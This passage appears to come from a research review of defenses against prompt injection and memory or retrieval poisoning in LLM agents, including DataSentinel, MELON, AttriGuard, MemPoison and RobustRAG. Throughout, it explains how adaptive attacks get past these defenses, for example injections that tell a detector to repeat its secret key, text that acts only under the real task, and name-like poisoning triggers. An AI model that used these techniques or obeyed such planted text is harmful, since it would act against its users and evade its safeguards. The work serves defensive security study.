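Some developers have given the attacker more information but very few tries. *SIEVE* (2025) presents a defense that checks tool results in several layers. Its adaptive attacker, the language model Kimi K2.6, received the scoring rules, the threshold and a record of how the defense had handled the original attack. Kimi then rewrote each injection once. The attack success rate rose from 5.9% to 7.5%, and utility during attacks fell from 43.8% to 38.4%. A single rewrite does not amount to a search, and even against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defense, half of Nasr and colleagues' searches needed 13 or more queries.

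In *AutoDojo*'s test of PIGuard, by contrast, the attacker could rewrite each text several times but didn't see the detector's scores. It succeeded in 28.0% of cases on GPT-4o-mini. Nasr and colleagues' search, which used the detector's scores and far more queries, succeeded in 49% to 71% on other models. Because the models, access to scores and number of queries all differed, the comparison can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the extra queries.

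Another kind of detector examines a model's internal activations instead of the text. *PIShield* (2025) trains a simple linear classifier on them and tests it against a white-box attacker that tries both to evade the detector and to make the attack work, as in Zhan and colleagues' combined loss. The detector still missed few injections on four benchmarks. *PIShield* suggests that the two goals may conflict. An injection has to make the model process data as an instruction, and if the activations always reveal that processing, no wording can hide it.

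This is a better reason for optimism than a low score on fixed texts, but the evidence for it is thin. Carlini and Wagner's image study also defeated a detector that read a network's inner layers. The search in PIShield's test may just have been bad at satisfying both goals, as optimized attacks on language models often are. Outside attackers would have to try a variety of searches before we could attribute the apparent contradiction between the goals to the detector itself.

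*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares several detectors of this kind on 2,000 attacks per model. The attacker rewrote some texts based only on how the target model behaved, and these replaced 53 of the attacks for one model and 234 for the other. This made the attacks somewhat better at hijacking the model, but none was optimized against a detector, because the attacker never received any detector's score.

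### Success rates in the human competition

Participants in Nasr and colleagues' study also produced 265 successful injections against Spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. For each defense, the organizers tested one combination of user task and malicious goal with and without the defense. The table gives the share of submissions that succeeded, first without the defense and then with it.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Grok 4 | GPT-5 Mini, medium |
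|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28.8% → 43.7% | 10.7% → 21.4% | 10.9% → 2.7% | 0.2% → 0.9% |
| Sandwiching | 4.4% → 3.0% | 5.3% → 12.0% | 14.3% → 7.8% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| PromptGuard | 9.3% → 23.8% | 4.7% → 7.8% | 1.5% → 8.9% | 1.4% → 1.3% |
| Protect AI | 2.9% → 4.8% | 12.8% → 32.5% | – | – |

The competition included 24 such comparisons for these four defenses, counting the models left out here. Attacks succeeded more often with the defense in 16 of them, less often in five and equally often in three. A detector can only withhold text, so it is hard to believe that adding one usually helps the attacker, as these counts would imply if taken literally.

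A more likely explanation is that different people, with different amounts of persistence, worked on each challenge. Suppose participants make 1,000 submissions and 50 succeed, a rate of 5%. One participant then tries to win the prize for the shortest text by submitting 200 trimmed versions of a successful submission, and 150 succeed. The rate is now 200 out of 1,200, or 17%, although the defense hasn't changed. The choice of task also matters. With no defense, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash ranged from 2.9% on one task to 28.8% on another, so we can't use the rates to rank the defenses either.

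The same noise means the competition can't show whether Spotlighting helps GPT-5 Mini. The attack success rate went from 0.2% to 0.9% at the medium reasoning setting and from 0.5% to 0.4% at the low one. The competition does show that people can get past these defenses without knowing anything about them.

### Detectors as one layer among several

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful as a limited part of a broader defense, because they are easy to add and block some unskilled attackers. Detectors vary in how well they do even this. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, AgentDojo's best-known attack text succeeded in 30% of cases with no defense, 28% with Model Armor, 26% with PromptGuard and 0% with PIGuard. The strongest evidence for using this kind of detector comes from PromptArmor, which stopped nearly all the fixed attack texts without lowering utility but required extra model calls.

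Stacking detectors makes attacks harder but may not stop an automated search. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of an attacker's texts. If their errors are independent, 1% get past both, and the attacker needs about 100 tries on average instead of 10. An automated search can easily make that many. Detectors trained on similar data also tend to make similar errors, in which case the second one adds less.

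Zhan and colleagues tested each defense alone and suggest that combining detectors could catch more attacks. This is plausible for some attacks, because a perplexity filter catches odd strings that a classifier may miss, but readable business text can get past both. Nasr and colleagues write that their attacks still succeeded against several guardrails at once, although they give no success rates for particular pairs of detectors.

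Meta SecAlign is a trained version of Llama-3.3 70B, so comparing the two shows what its training adds to a detector. Against the fixed attack text, this training and Model Armor seemed to work well together. With Model Armor, the attack success rate was 33% on Llama and 4% on Meta SecAlign. But the adaptive search succeeded in 82% of scenarios on both models. With PIGuard, the search succeeded in 61% on Llama and 64% on Meta SecAlign.

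The extra layer did slow the search. With each of the four detectors, the median successful search needed two to three times as many queries on Meta SecAlign as on Llama, for example 93 instead of 45 with PIGuard. Needing that many queries is a serious obstacle for a stranger who has to send each one as a real calendar invitation, but a minor one for an attacker who can run a copy of the whole system.

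## Do defenses that rely on a hidden test hold?

A hidden test gives a model a secret task alongside the suspicious data and detects an injection by its effect on the model rather than by its wording. This could avoid a weakness of ordinary classifiers, which miss malicious text that resembles normal business text. Two well-known defenses of this kind, DataSentinel and MELON, stopped nearly all static attacks but failed against text that affects the model one way during the test and another way afterwards. A newer defense, AttriGuard, has done better, though so far only in its developers' own adaptive test.

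### Known-answer detection

Suppose the developer of the calendar assistant adds known-answer detection, which uses a second model as a detector. For each calendar entry, software generates a random seven-letter secret key and asks the detector to repeat the key once and ignore the entry that follows. The detector should repeat the key if the entry is harmless, but it may instead follow an order in the entry, such as one to email a stranger. The software therefore flags any entry for which the key is missing from the output. An attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key, because there are about 8 billion possibilities.

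The method works badly with an ordinary model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) found in *DataSentinel* that it wrongly flagged up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of injections made with an optimized attack. A model that resists injection makes a poor detector because it ignores the injected instruction, repeats the key and lets the entry through. Liu and colleagues therefore trained their detector to be easier to hijack.

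### DataSentinel's minimax game

DataSentinel trains the detector against a simulated attacker with two aims. The injected text has to make the detector repeat the key, and it also has to make the main model carry out the attacker's task. Let g be the detector, f the main model, k the key, s the instruction to repeat it, u the user's instruction and y the output the attacker wants. Let x be data that contains an injection and x₀ clean data. The loss ℓ(k, g(s, x)) is low when the detector is likely to output k after reading s and x. The objective is

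min over g of { average of max over x of [ −ℓ(k, g(s, x)) − α · ℓ(y, f(u, x)) ] + β · average of ℓ(k, g(s, x₀)) }

where α and β are weights. As in adversarial training for image classifiers, the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, which changes g so that the detector fails to repeat the key when the data contains an injection and repeats it when the data is clean.

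Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so Liu and colleagues alternate between attack and training for three rounds, using one string of added tokens for all the injections in a round. They optimize the string with only 10 steps of GCG per round, a small fraction of a standard run. Training takes about three hours on one GPU and costs about $0.90. The detector therefore learns about plain instructions with odd tokens in front of them, which are a small part of what an attacker could write.

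In static tests across seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, DataSentinel wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean inputs and missed at most 7% of injections. The clean inputs were mostly ordinary sentences, though, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may flag data containing harmless instructions. For example, it might flag a calendar entry that asks guests to bring identification.

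Liu and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, always with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task. One attack optimized the whole text for 50 steps, drawing a new random key at each step because a real attacker wouldn't know the key. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of these texts when the user's task was something else, but 87% when it was also sentiment analysis. When the tasks match, the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction, only data that makes the model give the wrong label. Liu and colleagues concluded that DataSentinel remains highly effective as long as the two tasks differ.

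Nasr and colleagues tested that claim with two tasks, spam detection and sentiment analysis. They used reinforcement learning to find text that, placed before the data, would make the main model do one task when the user had asked for the other. The model reached over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task in both directions, about the same as with no defense, and the detector never stopped the attack. One successful text was an instruction to sort messages into spam and normal, using their sentiment as supporting evidence. This made the attacker's task look like a more careful version of the user's, so it is hard to separate "same task" from "different task". Both tasks require only a one-word label, so the result doesn't show how often such an attack would trigger a harmful tool call.

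### Why the key isn't hidden from the injected text

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) explains why this kind of detector is easy to fool. A detector can repeat the key despite an injection either because it ignores the injected instruction and follows the test, with probability ε₁, or because it follows an injected instruction that itself asks for the key, with probability ε₂. The attacker can write such an instruction without knowing the key, because the key is in the same input as the injected text and the model can copy it.

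An ordinary injection gets past the detector with probability ε₁, and one that includes a request for the key gets past with probability ε₁ + ε₂. DataSentinel's training lowers ε₁ by making the detector more likely to follow injected instructions, but this also raises ε₂. If ε₁ is 2% and ε₂ is 95%, the detector misses 2% of ordinary injections and 97% of those that include a request for the key.

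Choudhary and colleagues wrote such an attack by hand and called it DataFlip. Its text instructs the model to repeat a secret key if it has been told to, and otherwise to perform the attacker's task. In a separate check with 500 random keys, they used the injected text to ask the detector to add a certain word after the key. The detector added the word 94.8% of the time, which showed that in those cases it was obeying the injected text and not the test.

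In the full attack, DataSentinel caught about 1% to 13% of the texts for six of the seven attacker tasks. It caught 53.5% when the attacker's task was summarization, the task used to train the detector. The attack worked best on Claude Sonnet 4 with sentiment analysis as the attacker's task, where it scored about 89% for both passing the detector and getting the right answer, compared with 94% without the detector. The attack required no optimization and no access to the weights.

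Liu and colleagues had already tried a handwritten attack with the same kind of condition, and DataSentinel caught every case. DataFlip used firmer wording and described the test more closely. It also replaced the original data, whereas the earlier attack was added after the data. Nobody has tested which of these differences mattered. But the idea was the same, and DataSentinel's miss rate for sentiment analysis rose from 0% to about 94%, so the first attack's failure was weak evidence of the defense's strength. Jia and colleagues, who include all five of DataSentinel's developers, argue more generally that an attacker needs only one attack that works.

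Choudhary and colleagues also report that DataSentinel's training made the detector worse. The trained detector missed 46.5% to 98.7% of DataFlip's texts, depending on the attacker's task, while the untrained model missed 4.5% to 11.7%. But the untrained model also flagged 79% to 100% of clean inputs, so its lower miss rate is weaker evidence against the training than it appears.

Training on conditional injections might help against DataFlip itself, but there are countless ways to phrase the condition. The detector would also have to learn to follow injected instructions in general but refuse instructions to output the key. Choudhary and colleagues recommend dropping the requirement that the detector follow injected instructions, though they concede that this essentially turns it back into an ordinary classifier.

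A developer could instead use the main model as its own detector, hoping that any text which fails to hijack it during the test will also fail afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried this with models trained by StruQ and SecAlign. The optimized attack passed the test in 99% of cases with StruQ and 95% with SecAlign. Only 5% and 4% of the texts that passed then made the model do the attacker's task, but accuracy on the user's task fell from 0.65 to 0.45 with StruQ and from 0.70 to 0.50 with SecAlign. So the same model can respond differently to the same text depending on its task, and an attacker can exploit this difference.

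### MELON: running the agent twice

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies a hidden test to the agent's actions. It is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next tool call depends mostly on the injected text and hardly at all on the user's request. Before the agent acts, MELON therefore runs it a second time with the same tool results, but replaces the user's task with a neutral one, which is to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.

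Suppose the calendar entry orders the agent to email the stranger. The agent proposes that email in the real run and again in the neutral run, where it has not seen the question about the guest list. Because the two runs match, MELON stops the email. If the entry is harmless, the neutral run should produce only a summary, so nothing in the real run would match it.

The two runs may make the same tool call at different times, since the real one might finish the user's task first. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the neutral run and compares each new call in the real run with the whole list. It turns the calls into vectors that represent their meaning and raises an alarm if the similarity of any pair exceeds 0.8. For emails, it compares only the recipients, because the agent may word the message differently each time. A tool call in the neutral run alone doesn't raise an alarm, because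 many injections that work there fail to distract the agent from a real request.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, four fixed attack texts succeeded in an average of 16.06% of cases without a defense and 0.24% with MELON. MELON reduced utility without an attack from 80% to 68%, and its second run roughly doubled the cost of model calls. It also raised nine false alarms on harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues consider such requests a real security risk. Most of the attacks that MELON missed affected only the agent's reply, for instance by making it urge the user to buy something expensive, and involved no malicious tool call.

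### Text that acts only under the real task

MELON blocks a malicious call only if a similar one appears in the neutral run. Let A be the event that the agent makes the malicious call in the real run, and B the event that the neutral run contains a match. The attack succeeds with probability

P(A) · (1 − P(B | A))

A blunt order works about equally well under any task. If P(A) is 0.5 and P(B | A) is 0.98, the attack succeeds 1% of the time. But an attacker can tie the malicious action to the user's request, such as by presenting the email as a step the agent must complete before it can see the guest list. An agent that is only summarizing has no reason to take that step. If P(A) is 0.8 and P(B | A) falls to 0.1, the attack succeeds 72% of the time.

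Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search found texts like this without being told how MELON works. It succeeded in 76% of scenarios on Llama-3.3-70B, where Zhu and colleagues had measured an average of 1.27% for fixed texts. Nasr and colleagues attribute the discovery of such texts to chance, though the search's feedback would also have favored them once they appeared. When the model writing the texts was given full details of MELON, it quickly learned to tell any system that was merely summarizing the text to disregard the malicious part, and the success rate rose to 95%. Human participants, who had no details of the defense, produced 69 successful injections.

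### Can a random test stay secret?

Kerckhoffs's principle allows a secret key because the owner can quickly replace a key that leaks. Replacing a leaked design means inventing and testing a new defense, and every copy of the old one stays exposed in the meantime. MELON's neutral task is part of its design, which is public. In Nasr and colleagues' test, keeping the design from the attacker lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points, but the attacker still succeeded in three scenarios out of four.

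Choosing the hidden test at random for each run, like a key, doesn't help. Known-answer detection already does this with its secret string, but an attacker can insert text that instructs the detector to repeat the string. An attacker has no comparable way to make a cipher system reveal its key.

Randomizing MELON's neutral task would probably defeat an attack text that mentions only summarizing, but not one that acts only when someone asks about the guest list. Zhu and colleagues replaced the summary task with sentiment analysis, grammar checking and translation, and the success rate of a fixed attack text stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%, so a developer could switch among such tasks without weakening the defense much. However, the attacker doesn't need to predict which task will come up, because the guest-list text stays inactive under all of them. Choudhary and colleagues make the same argument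 about concealing the instruction in known-answer detection. The test always differs from the user's real task, and an attacker can exploit that difference without naming the test.

Running several random tests doesn't remove the problem either. If a share q of possible tests would detect an attack text, the text passes n independently chosen tests with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.3 and n = 5, that is about 17%, so the tests catch most such attacks. But if no possible test would detect the text (q = 0), it always passes, however many tests the developer runs.

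MELON's title calls the defense "provable" because of a similar calculation. Zhu and colleagues average the similarity between real and neutral calls over n neutral tasks and flag the agent if the average exceeds a threshold θ. If μ is the expected similarity during an attack, the chance of missing the attack is at most exp(−2n(μ − θ)²). With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, this is about 0.0003. The bound holds only if μ is greater than θ, and an adaptive attacker writes text to push μ below θ.

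Random tests would be harder to evade if the developer drew them from questions that users actually ask. An attacker who couldn't predict the user's question would then struggle to write text that acts on that question and stays inactive on the others. But the stranger can guess that someone who opens the calendar entry wants to know about the event. Realistic tests would also lead to tool calls of their own, and some of these would match legitimate calls in the real run and cause false alarms. Zhu and colleagues chose their neutral tasks partly because such tasks rarely need tools. Randomization can therefore make attacks harder in some settings, but the objection still holds when the attacker can roughly predict the user's question.

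### AttriGuard: weakening the data instead of hiding the task

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a defense of the same name that reverses MELON's comparison. MELON removes the user's task, keeps the data and blocks calls that still appear. AttriGuard keeps the user's task, weakens the force of any instructions in the data and blocks calls that disappear. Making a text act only under the real task doesn't help it evade AttriGuard, because both runs contain that task.

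He and colleagues define the influence of the data on a tool call c as

CE(c) = log p(c | original data) − log p(c | weakened data)

Suppose the agent emails the stranger with probability 0.6 after reading the original entry and 0.01 after reading the weakened one. The influence is log 60, or about 4.1. If the probability of looking up the guest list falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, the influence is about 0.05, which suggests that the user's question caused the call. These probabilities usually aren't available for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the agent once on the weakened data and checks whether it still makes the call.

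A language model weakens the data in up to three steps. It turns code-like structures into plain prose, rewrites commands as reports of what the text says, and tones down claims that one action is necessary for another. For example, an entry that says the agent must send an email to unlock the guest list now says only that an email is relevant to the list. The agent's earlier actions stay the same in both runs, so small differences in planning don't build up. If the same tool appears in both runs but with different arguments, another model judges whether the proposed call still fits the user's request. If a call fails the test, AttriGuard blocks it and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

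None of the static attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, which reduced utility by about 3% and used roughly twice as many tokens as an undefended agent. He et al. then ran an evolutionary attack adapted from Nasr et al.'s method. The attacker knew the whole defense and the user's task, and could see how the defense responded to each attempt. The attack succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against other defenses that had done well in static tests.

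This is better evidence than a test in which the attacker doesn't know the design, because AttriGuard couldn't rely on secrecy. But DataSentinel also looked strong in its developers' adaptive tests, and outsiders broke it within months. AttriGuard uses one model to rewrite the attacker's text and sometimes another to judge the resulting call, and an attacker could target either. Zhan and colleagues similarly made a paraphrasing model copy their attack unchanged.

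The tests also left out 62 of AgentDojo's 944 pairs of user task and malicious goal. In these, the malicious goal required only a text reply from the agent, or the user had let outside content decide exactly what the agent should do. Because the agent still reads untrusted data while it plans its actions, He and colleagues don't claim AttriGuard is provably robust.

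## Do defenses of an agent's memory and retrieved documents hold?

Filters for stored records and retrieved documents catch many known attacks, but often miss them once an attacker changes the wording or just the length. Answering from each document separately and then taking a vote is guaranteed to resist poisoning, as long as poisoned documents are a small enough minority. Warnings against storing false memories have worked on some models and failed on others.

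### What a poisoned record must do

Suppose the stranger's calendar entry gets the assistant to remember that the user wants all invitations copied to the stranger's address. This does no harm unless the agent stores the record, retrieves it in a later session and acts on it. The chance of harm in one later session is therefore

P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | retrieved)

and a defense can lower any of the three factors.

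*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each step of "sleeper memory poisoning" succeeds. In this attack, a document makes an assistant store a false memory about its user. When the attacker's goal was a later action, the undefended Kimi-K2.6 stored the memory in 81% of cases. If the user later asked for something related, a memory manager retrieved the memory 95% of the time, and Kimi acted on a retrieved memory 82% of the time. Multiplying these three rates gives about a 63% chance of harm. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to 18% and use to 12%, which gives a chance of less than 2%.

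An agent can store a record without being told to. Dash and colleagues describe four ways agents write to memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, decide that a fact is worth keeping, summarize a long conversation when it runs out of space, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Only the first requires an instruction in the attacker's text. An attacker could instead make a false claim, or repeat it in several calendar entries so that a summary treats it as important. Such text contains little that a detector looking for commands could flag.

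Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted records in agents' memory through emails that looked harmless, such as one claiming that a colleague's address had changed. Across five agent designs, the agents stored about 98% of the records, and about 60% went on to affect a later task. Their proposed defense, AM-Sentry, combines a stricter policy on what to save with a screen for retrieved records, and they report that it greatly reduced the attack's success. However, they designed the attack for agents without AM-Sentry, so this result doesn't show how well the defense would work against an email written to satisfy its policy and pass its screen.

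### Triggers that retrieve a poisoned record

Many agent memories search by meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the memory returns the records whose vectors are closest to the query's. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack, the attacker optimizes a trigger, a few tokens that move any query containing them into a part of the vector space with no ordinary records. The attacker then plants a record there that contains the same tokens. Queries with the trigger retrieve the poisoned record, while other queries retrieve ordinary ones, so the agent seems to work normally. AgentPoison assumes that the attacker can write directly to the memory.

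Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, use the same idea in an attack that needs only conversation with the agent. Let xᵢ be an ordinary text with the trigger added, E(xᵢ) its vector, μ the average of these vectors, and cₙ the center of the n-th cluster of ordinary texts. The search for a trigger tries to lower two losses:

L_together = average over i of ‖E(xᵢ) − μ‖²

L_apart = average over i and n of max(0, δ − ‖E(xᵢ) − cₙ‖)

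The first is low when all texts with the trigger are close together. The second is zero when each of these texts is at least δ away from every ordinary cluster. If δ is 1 and a text is 0.7 away from one cluster, that pair contributes 0.3 to the average.

Wang and colleagues adapted the AgentPoison attack to conversation and tested it against two defenses. The first was a perplexity filter that checked each record before storage. The attack never succeeded at the two strictest thresholds, but succeeded in 17% and 39% of cases at the two looser ones. The strictest threshold also rejected useful records, and accuracy on ordinary questions was 75%, compared with 89% at the loosest. The second defense had a model rephrase both the records and the user's queries. The attack never succeeded with any of the four rephrasing models, probably because it works only if its exact trigger survives rephrasing.

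AgentPoison's trigger was not designed to survive rewriting, so its failure is weak evidence that rephrasing works as a defense. Many memory systems already extract the facts that seem important and store them in new words. Their developers did not intend this as a security measure, but AgentPoison succeeded in at most 2% of cases with Mem0, one such system, compared with 43% to 72% when the agent stored text verbatim. Mem0 dropped the trigger as noise, stored it apart from the malicious content, or reworded it.

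MemPoison targets these three problems. It links the trigger and the malicious content in one statement that makes sense only with both, so the memory system tends to keep them together. It also makes the trigger look like a name, because models usually copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. To do this, the search uses a name-recognition model to shortlist token swaps, then picks the swap that best lowers the two losses above.

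With one poisoned record among 2,000 ordinary ones, MemPoison succeeded in 91% to 95% of cases on Mem0 and in 77% to 90% on two other selective memory systems. Without the linking statement, it never succeeded on Mem0. The full attack succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases against rephrasing and in 40% against a perplexity filter at its strictest threshold. The attack's search did not optimize for passing this filter, so an attacker who added that objective could probably raise the 40%.

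The trigger must appear in the victim's later query, which makes the attack harder. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide the trigger in a document that the victim asks the agent to read.

They also tried MemPoison on Hermes, an open-source agent whose model selects what to store. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. When separate software did the storing and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, the attack succeeded in 88% of cases. Claude was evidently much better at keeping a suspicious record out of memory than at ignoring one already there. A developer could therefore gain a lot of protection by letting a resistant model control what goes into memory. But Wang and colleagues don't report adapting the attack to Claude, so an adapted attack might succeed more than 12% of the time.

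### Planting records through ordinary queries

Some agents use one memory for all their users. A hospital assistant might save successful queries as examples to guide later ones. MINJA, an attack from 2025, lets an ordinary user poison such a memory. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data has moved to patient B's record. If the agent follows the note, it looks up B and may save the exchange as an example. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter notes until the saved examples look almost normal. When a nurse later asks about patient A, the agent may retrieve these examples and return B's data.

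MINJA's developers reported that more than 95% of injections succeeded and that the attack led to wrong answers in more than 70% of cases on most datasets. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a hospital-records agent under different conditions. Their agent retrieves the stored questions with the smallest edit distance, meaning those that need the fewest single-character changes to match the new question.

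| Genuine records before the attack | Records retrieved per query | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 6–7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to stop most attacks, although only two of them concerned the patient in question. The nurse's question resembles those two records more than it resembles the attacker's questions, which also contain patient B's number. In the last two rows, the attacker sent four malicious queries instead of two. The memory would then hold six genuine and four poisoned records, so an agent that retrieves ten would retrieve all the poisoned ones.

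MINJA's original figures therefore seem too high for a memory that already contains good records on the same subject. The MemPoison tests also support this. With 2,000 ordinary records in memory, MINJA succeeded in 6% to 45% of cases with verbatim storage and in 1% to 26% with selective memory.

Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very hard in real hospitals because their systems hold millions of records. But records about other patients barely compete with the poisoned ones for retrieval, so the number of records about patient A may matter much more than the total. The study covers only one pair of patients and one question. The attacker used 50 prepared notes and didn't revise them to get closer to the nurse's wording, so the low figures come from a static attack.

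In the same study, one defense had a model give each new record a trust score and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the defense rejected all 23 candidate records, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it stored 82 records, 54 of them poisoned, and gave every one the highest possible score. The attack used a fixed list of 101 queries, so the defense failed even though the attacker did not adapt to it.

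### Filtering poisoned documents

PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on retrieved documents, plants two-part passages. The first part copies the question the attacker expects a user to ask, so that the search returns the passage. The second part supports the attacker's false answer. According to *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), five such passages per question are enough for a success rate above 90%.

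TrustRAG defends against poisoned passages in two stages. It first groups the retrieved passages by similarity and removes groups whose passages are suspiciously alike, because passages written to push the same answer tend to resemble each other. The model then compares the remaining passages with information from its training and tries to resolve any conflicts before answering. Another defense, RAGuard, checks how similar each passage is to the question and how much the probability of the text differs between the passage's two halves.

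Kumar and Sahaym suspected that such filters were mainly detecting the copied question. They deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages and changed nothing else. The search still returned 93% of the passages, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. To test TrustRAG's first stage, they padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled, meaningless words until they were as long as ordinary ones, and the share it missed rose from 0% to 83%. TrustRAG's second stage might still have caught some of those passages or kept the model from relying on them.

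A filter can still rank passages well after such a change yet let nearly all the poisoned ones through. Suppose ordinary passages have suspicion scores around 0.1, poisoned ones around 0.9, and the filter blocks everything above 0.5. If an edit lowers the poisoned scores to 0.3, they still exceed the ordinary scores, but the filter no longer blocks those passages. Something similar happened to a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained themselves. After the padding, a poisoned passage still scored higher than an ordinary one about 95% of the time, but the filter missed 98.6% of poisoned passages at its normal threshold. A new threshold that blocked 5% of ordinary passages reduced the misses to 32%.

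These edits are much simpler than an adaptive search. An attacker who knew about Kumar and Sahaym's filter got 97.7% of poisoned documents past it. Kumar and Sahaym re-implemented the published filters, so some results might differ with the original code. Still, the problem seems widespread. In 8 of the 21 published evaluations they examined, the poisoned passages verifiably contained the target question. In another five, the poisoned passages stood out by their length or repeated text. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how often the deployed filter blocked harmless documents.

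TriShieldRAG is another filtering defense. Its developers tested it on PoisonedRAG passages with and without a word-for-word copy of the question. Kumar and Sahaym report that the filter's performance collapsed without the copy, so it had depended on a feature that an attacker can delete.

### Voting and the limits of a certificate

RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each passage separately, so that one passage can't affect how the model reads another. Software then combines the answers, most simply by majority vote. The defense doesn't try to recognize poisoned passages.

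Suppose the user asks which hall the networking event is in, and the search returns ten passages from a shared folder. Seven are genuine and lead the model to answer Hall A. The stranger wrote the other three, which lead it to answer Hall B. Hall A wins by seven votes to three. The stranger can't get more than three votes from those passages, however often they rewrite them. If the stranger had written six of the ten, Hall B would win by six votes to four.

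A certificate is a proof that a given number of poisoned passages can't change the result. Suppose that before the attack, a passages support the right answer and b support the most common wrong one. Each poisoned passage takes the place of one of the ten. In the worst case, it replaces a vote for the right answer with a vote for the wrong one, so p poisoned passages leave at least a − p votes on one side and at most b + p on the other. The right answer is certain to win if

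a − p > b + p, or p < (a − b)/2

If all ten genuine passages support Hall A, the vote tolerates up to four poisoned passages. If eight support Hall A and two contain an old plan that says Hall B, three poisoned passages can produce a tie at five votes each, so the certificate covers only two.

Within its limit, the certificate holds against every possible text, including the best one an adaptive attacker could find. A few image defenses came with similar mathematical proofs. RobustRAG's actual aggregation is more elaborate than a vote, because two answers can agree without using the same words, but its guarantee also depends on how many retrieved passages are poisoned.

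The limit applies to the passages that the search returns, not the whole collection. Even if a folder contains thousands of genuine guides, the stranger's planted ones could make up a majority of the results if they match the question better. PoisonedRAG's usual five passages would be enough to force a tie in a search that returns ten, and would fill all the results in a search that returns five.

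Voting also works poorly when the right answer combines facts from two passages, since the model never reads them together. It helps less with an agent's memory than with a large collection of documents, because an agent may have only one record of, for example, a colleague's email address. If that record is poisoned, there are no genuine records to outvote it.

### Telling the model what not to remember

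A developer can also instruct the model not to store memories suggested by outside documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several such defenses on six models. One adds a simple warning to the model's prompt, and another uses an automated search to improve the warning. A third puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to form memories from it. A fourth combines the tags with the simple warning.

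The attack uses one reusable template that can carry any false memory. An attacker model proposes templates, and a second model explains why some failed. Pulipaka and colleagues made the attack adaptive by repeating this search with access to the defended prompt format. The table shows how often four of the models stored false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs under the original and adapted attacks.

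| Defense | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original attack only) | 99.4% | 99.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Simple warning | 96.8% → 93.2% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 89.4% → 96.6% |
| Improved warning | 0.0% → 2.6% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% |
| Tags | 69.6% → 84.0% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% |
| Tags and simple warning | 16.0% → 26.4% | 1.8% → 2.6% | 3.4% → 3.0% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

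In a static test, the improved warning appears to work well for all four models. Against adaptive attacks, it still works fairly well on GPT-5.4 but fails on Kimi in nearly two-thirds of cases. These figures measure only whether the model stored the memory. For questions related to the memory, Pulipaka and colleagues measured a retrieval rate of 91% and a usage rate of 78% on Kimi without a defense. If those rates also apply with the warning, adapting the attack raised the chance of an affected answer on Kimi from about 4% to 46%.

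The tags did much better on Kimi and GPT-5.5, where adaptation made almost no difference. They did poorly on DeepSeek, so a developer can't assume that a defense tested on one model will protect another. In several cases, the adaptive search failed to find an attack as good as the original, which makes the low attack success rates against the tags less convincing.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, storing none of the false memories in these tests with either the improved warning or the tags, before or after adaptation. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one search method. Without an added defense, Claude stored 64.2% of the false memories about preferences and beliefs, but only 6.5% of those meant to cause a later action.

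Pulipaka and colleagues also manually tested 25 previously successful attacks on each of three commercial chat websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored 24 of the false memories, and Kimi stored 22. So the attack works on real products, but the rates are high partly because the researchers picked attacks that had already succeeded.

They also tested two kinds of detector, one that scans documents for poisoning attempts and one that reads a model's internal activations. Both separated poisoned from ordinary documents well. However, the comparison of original and adapted attacks covers only the prompt defenses, so the detectors' good results so far apply only to attacks that were not adapted to evade them.

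### Attacking a defense that has its own memory

Some attacks spread a harmful plan over many steps, each of which looks innocent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents ShadowMem, a defense against such attacks. Its memory manager keeps a short security record of what the user asked for and anything suspicious so far. A judge uses this record to approve or reject each action before the agent carries it out. A small model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both memory manager and judge.

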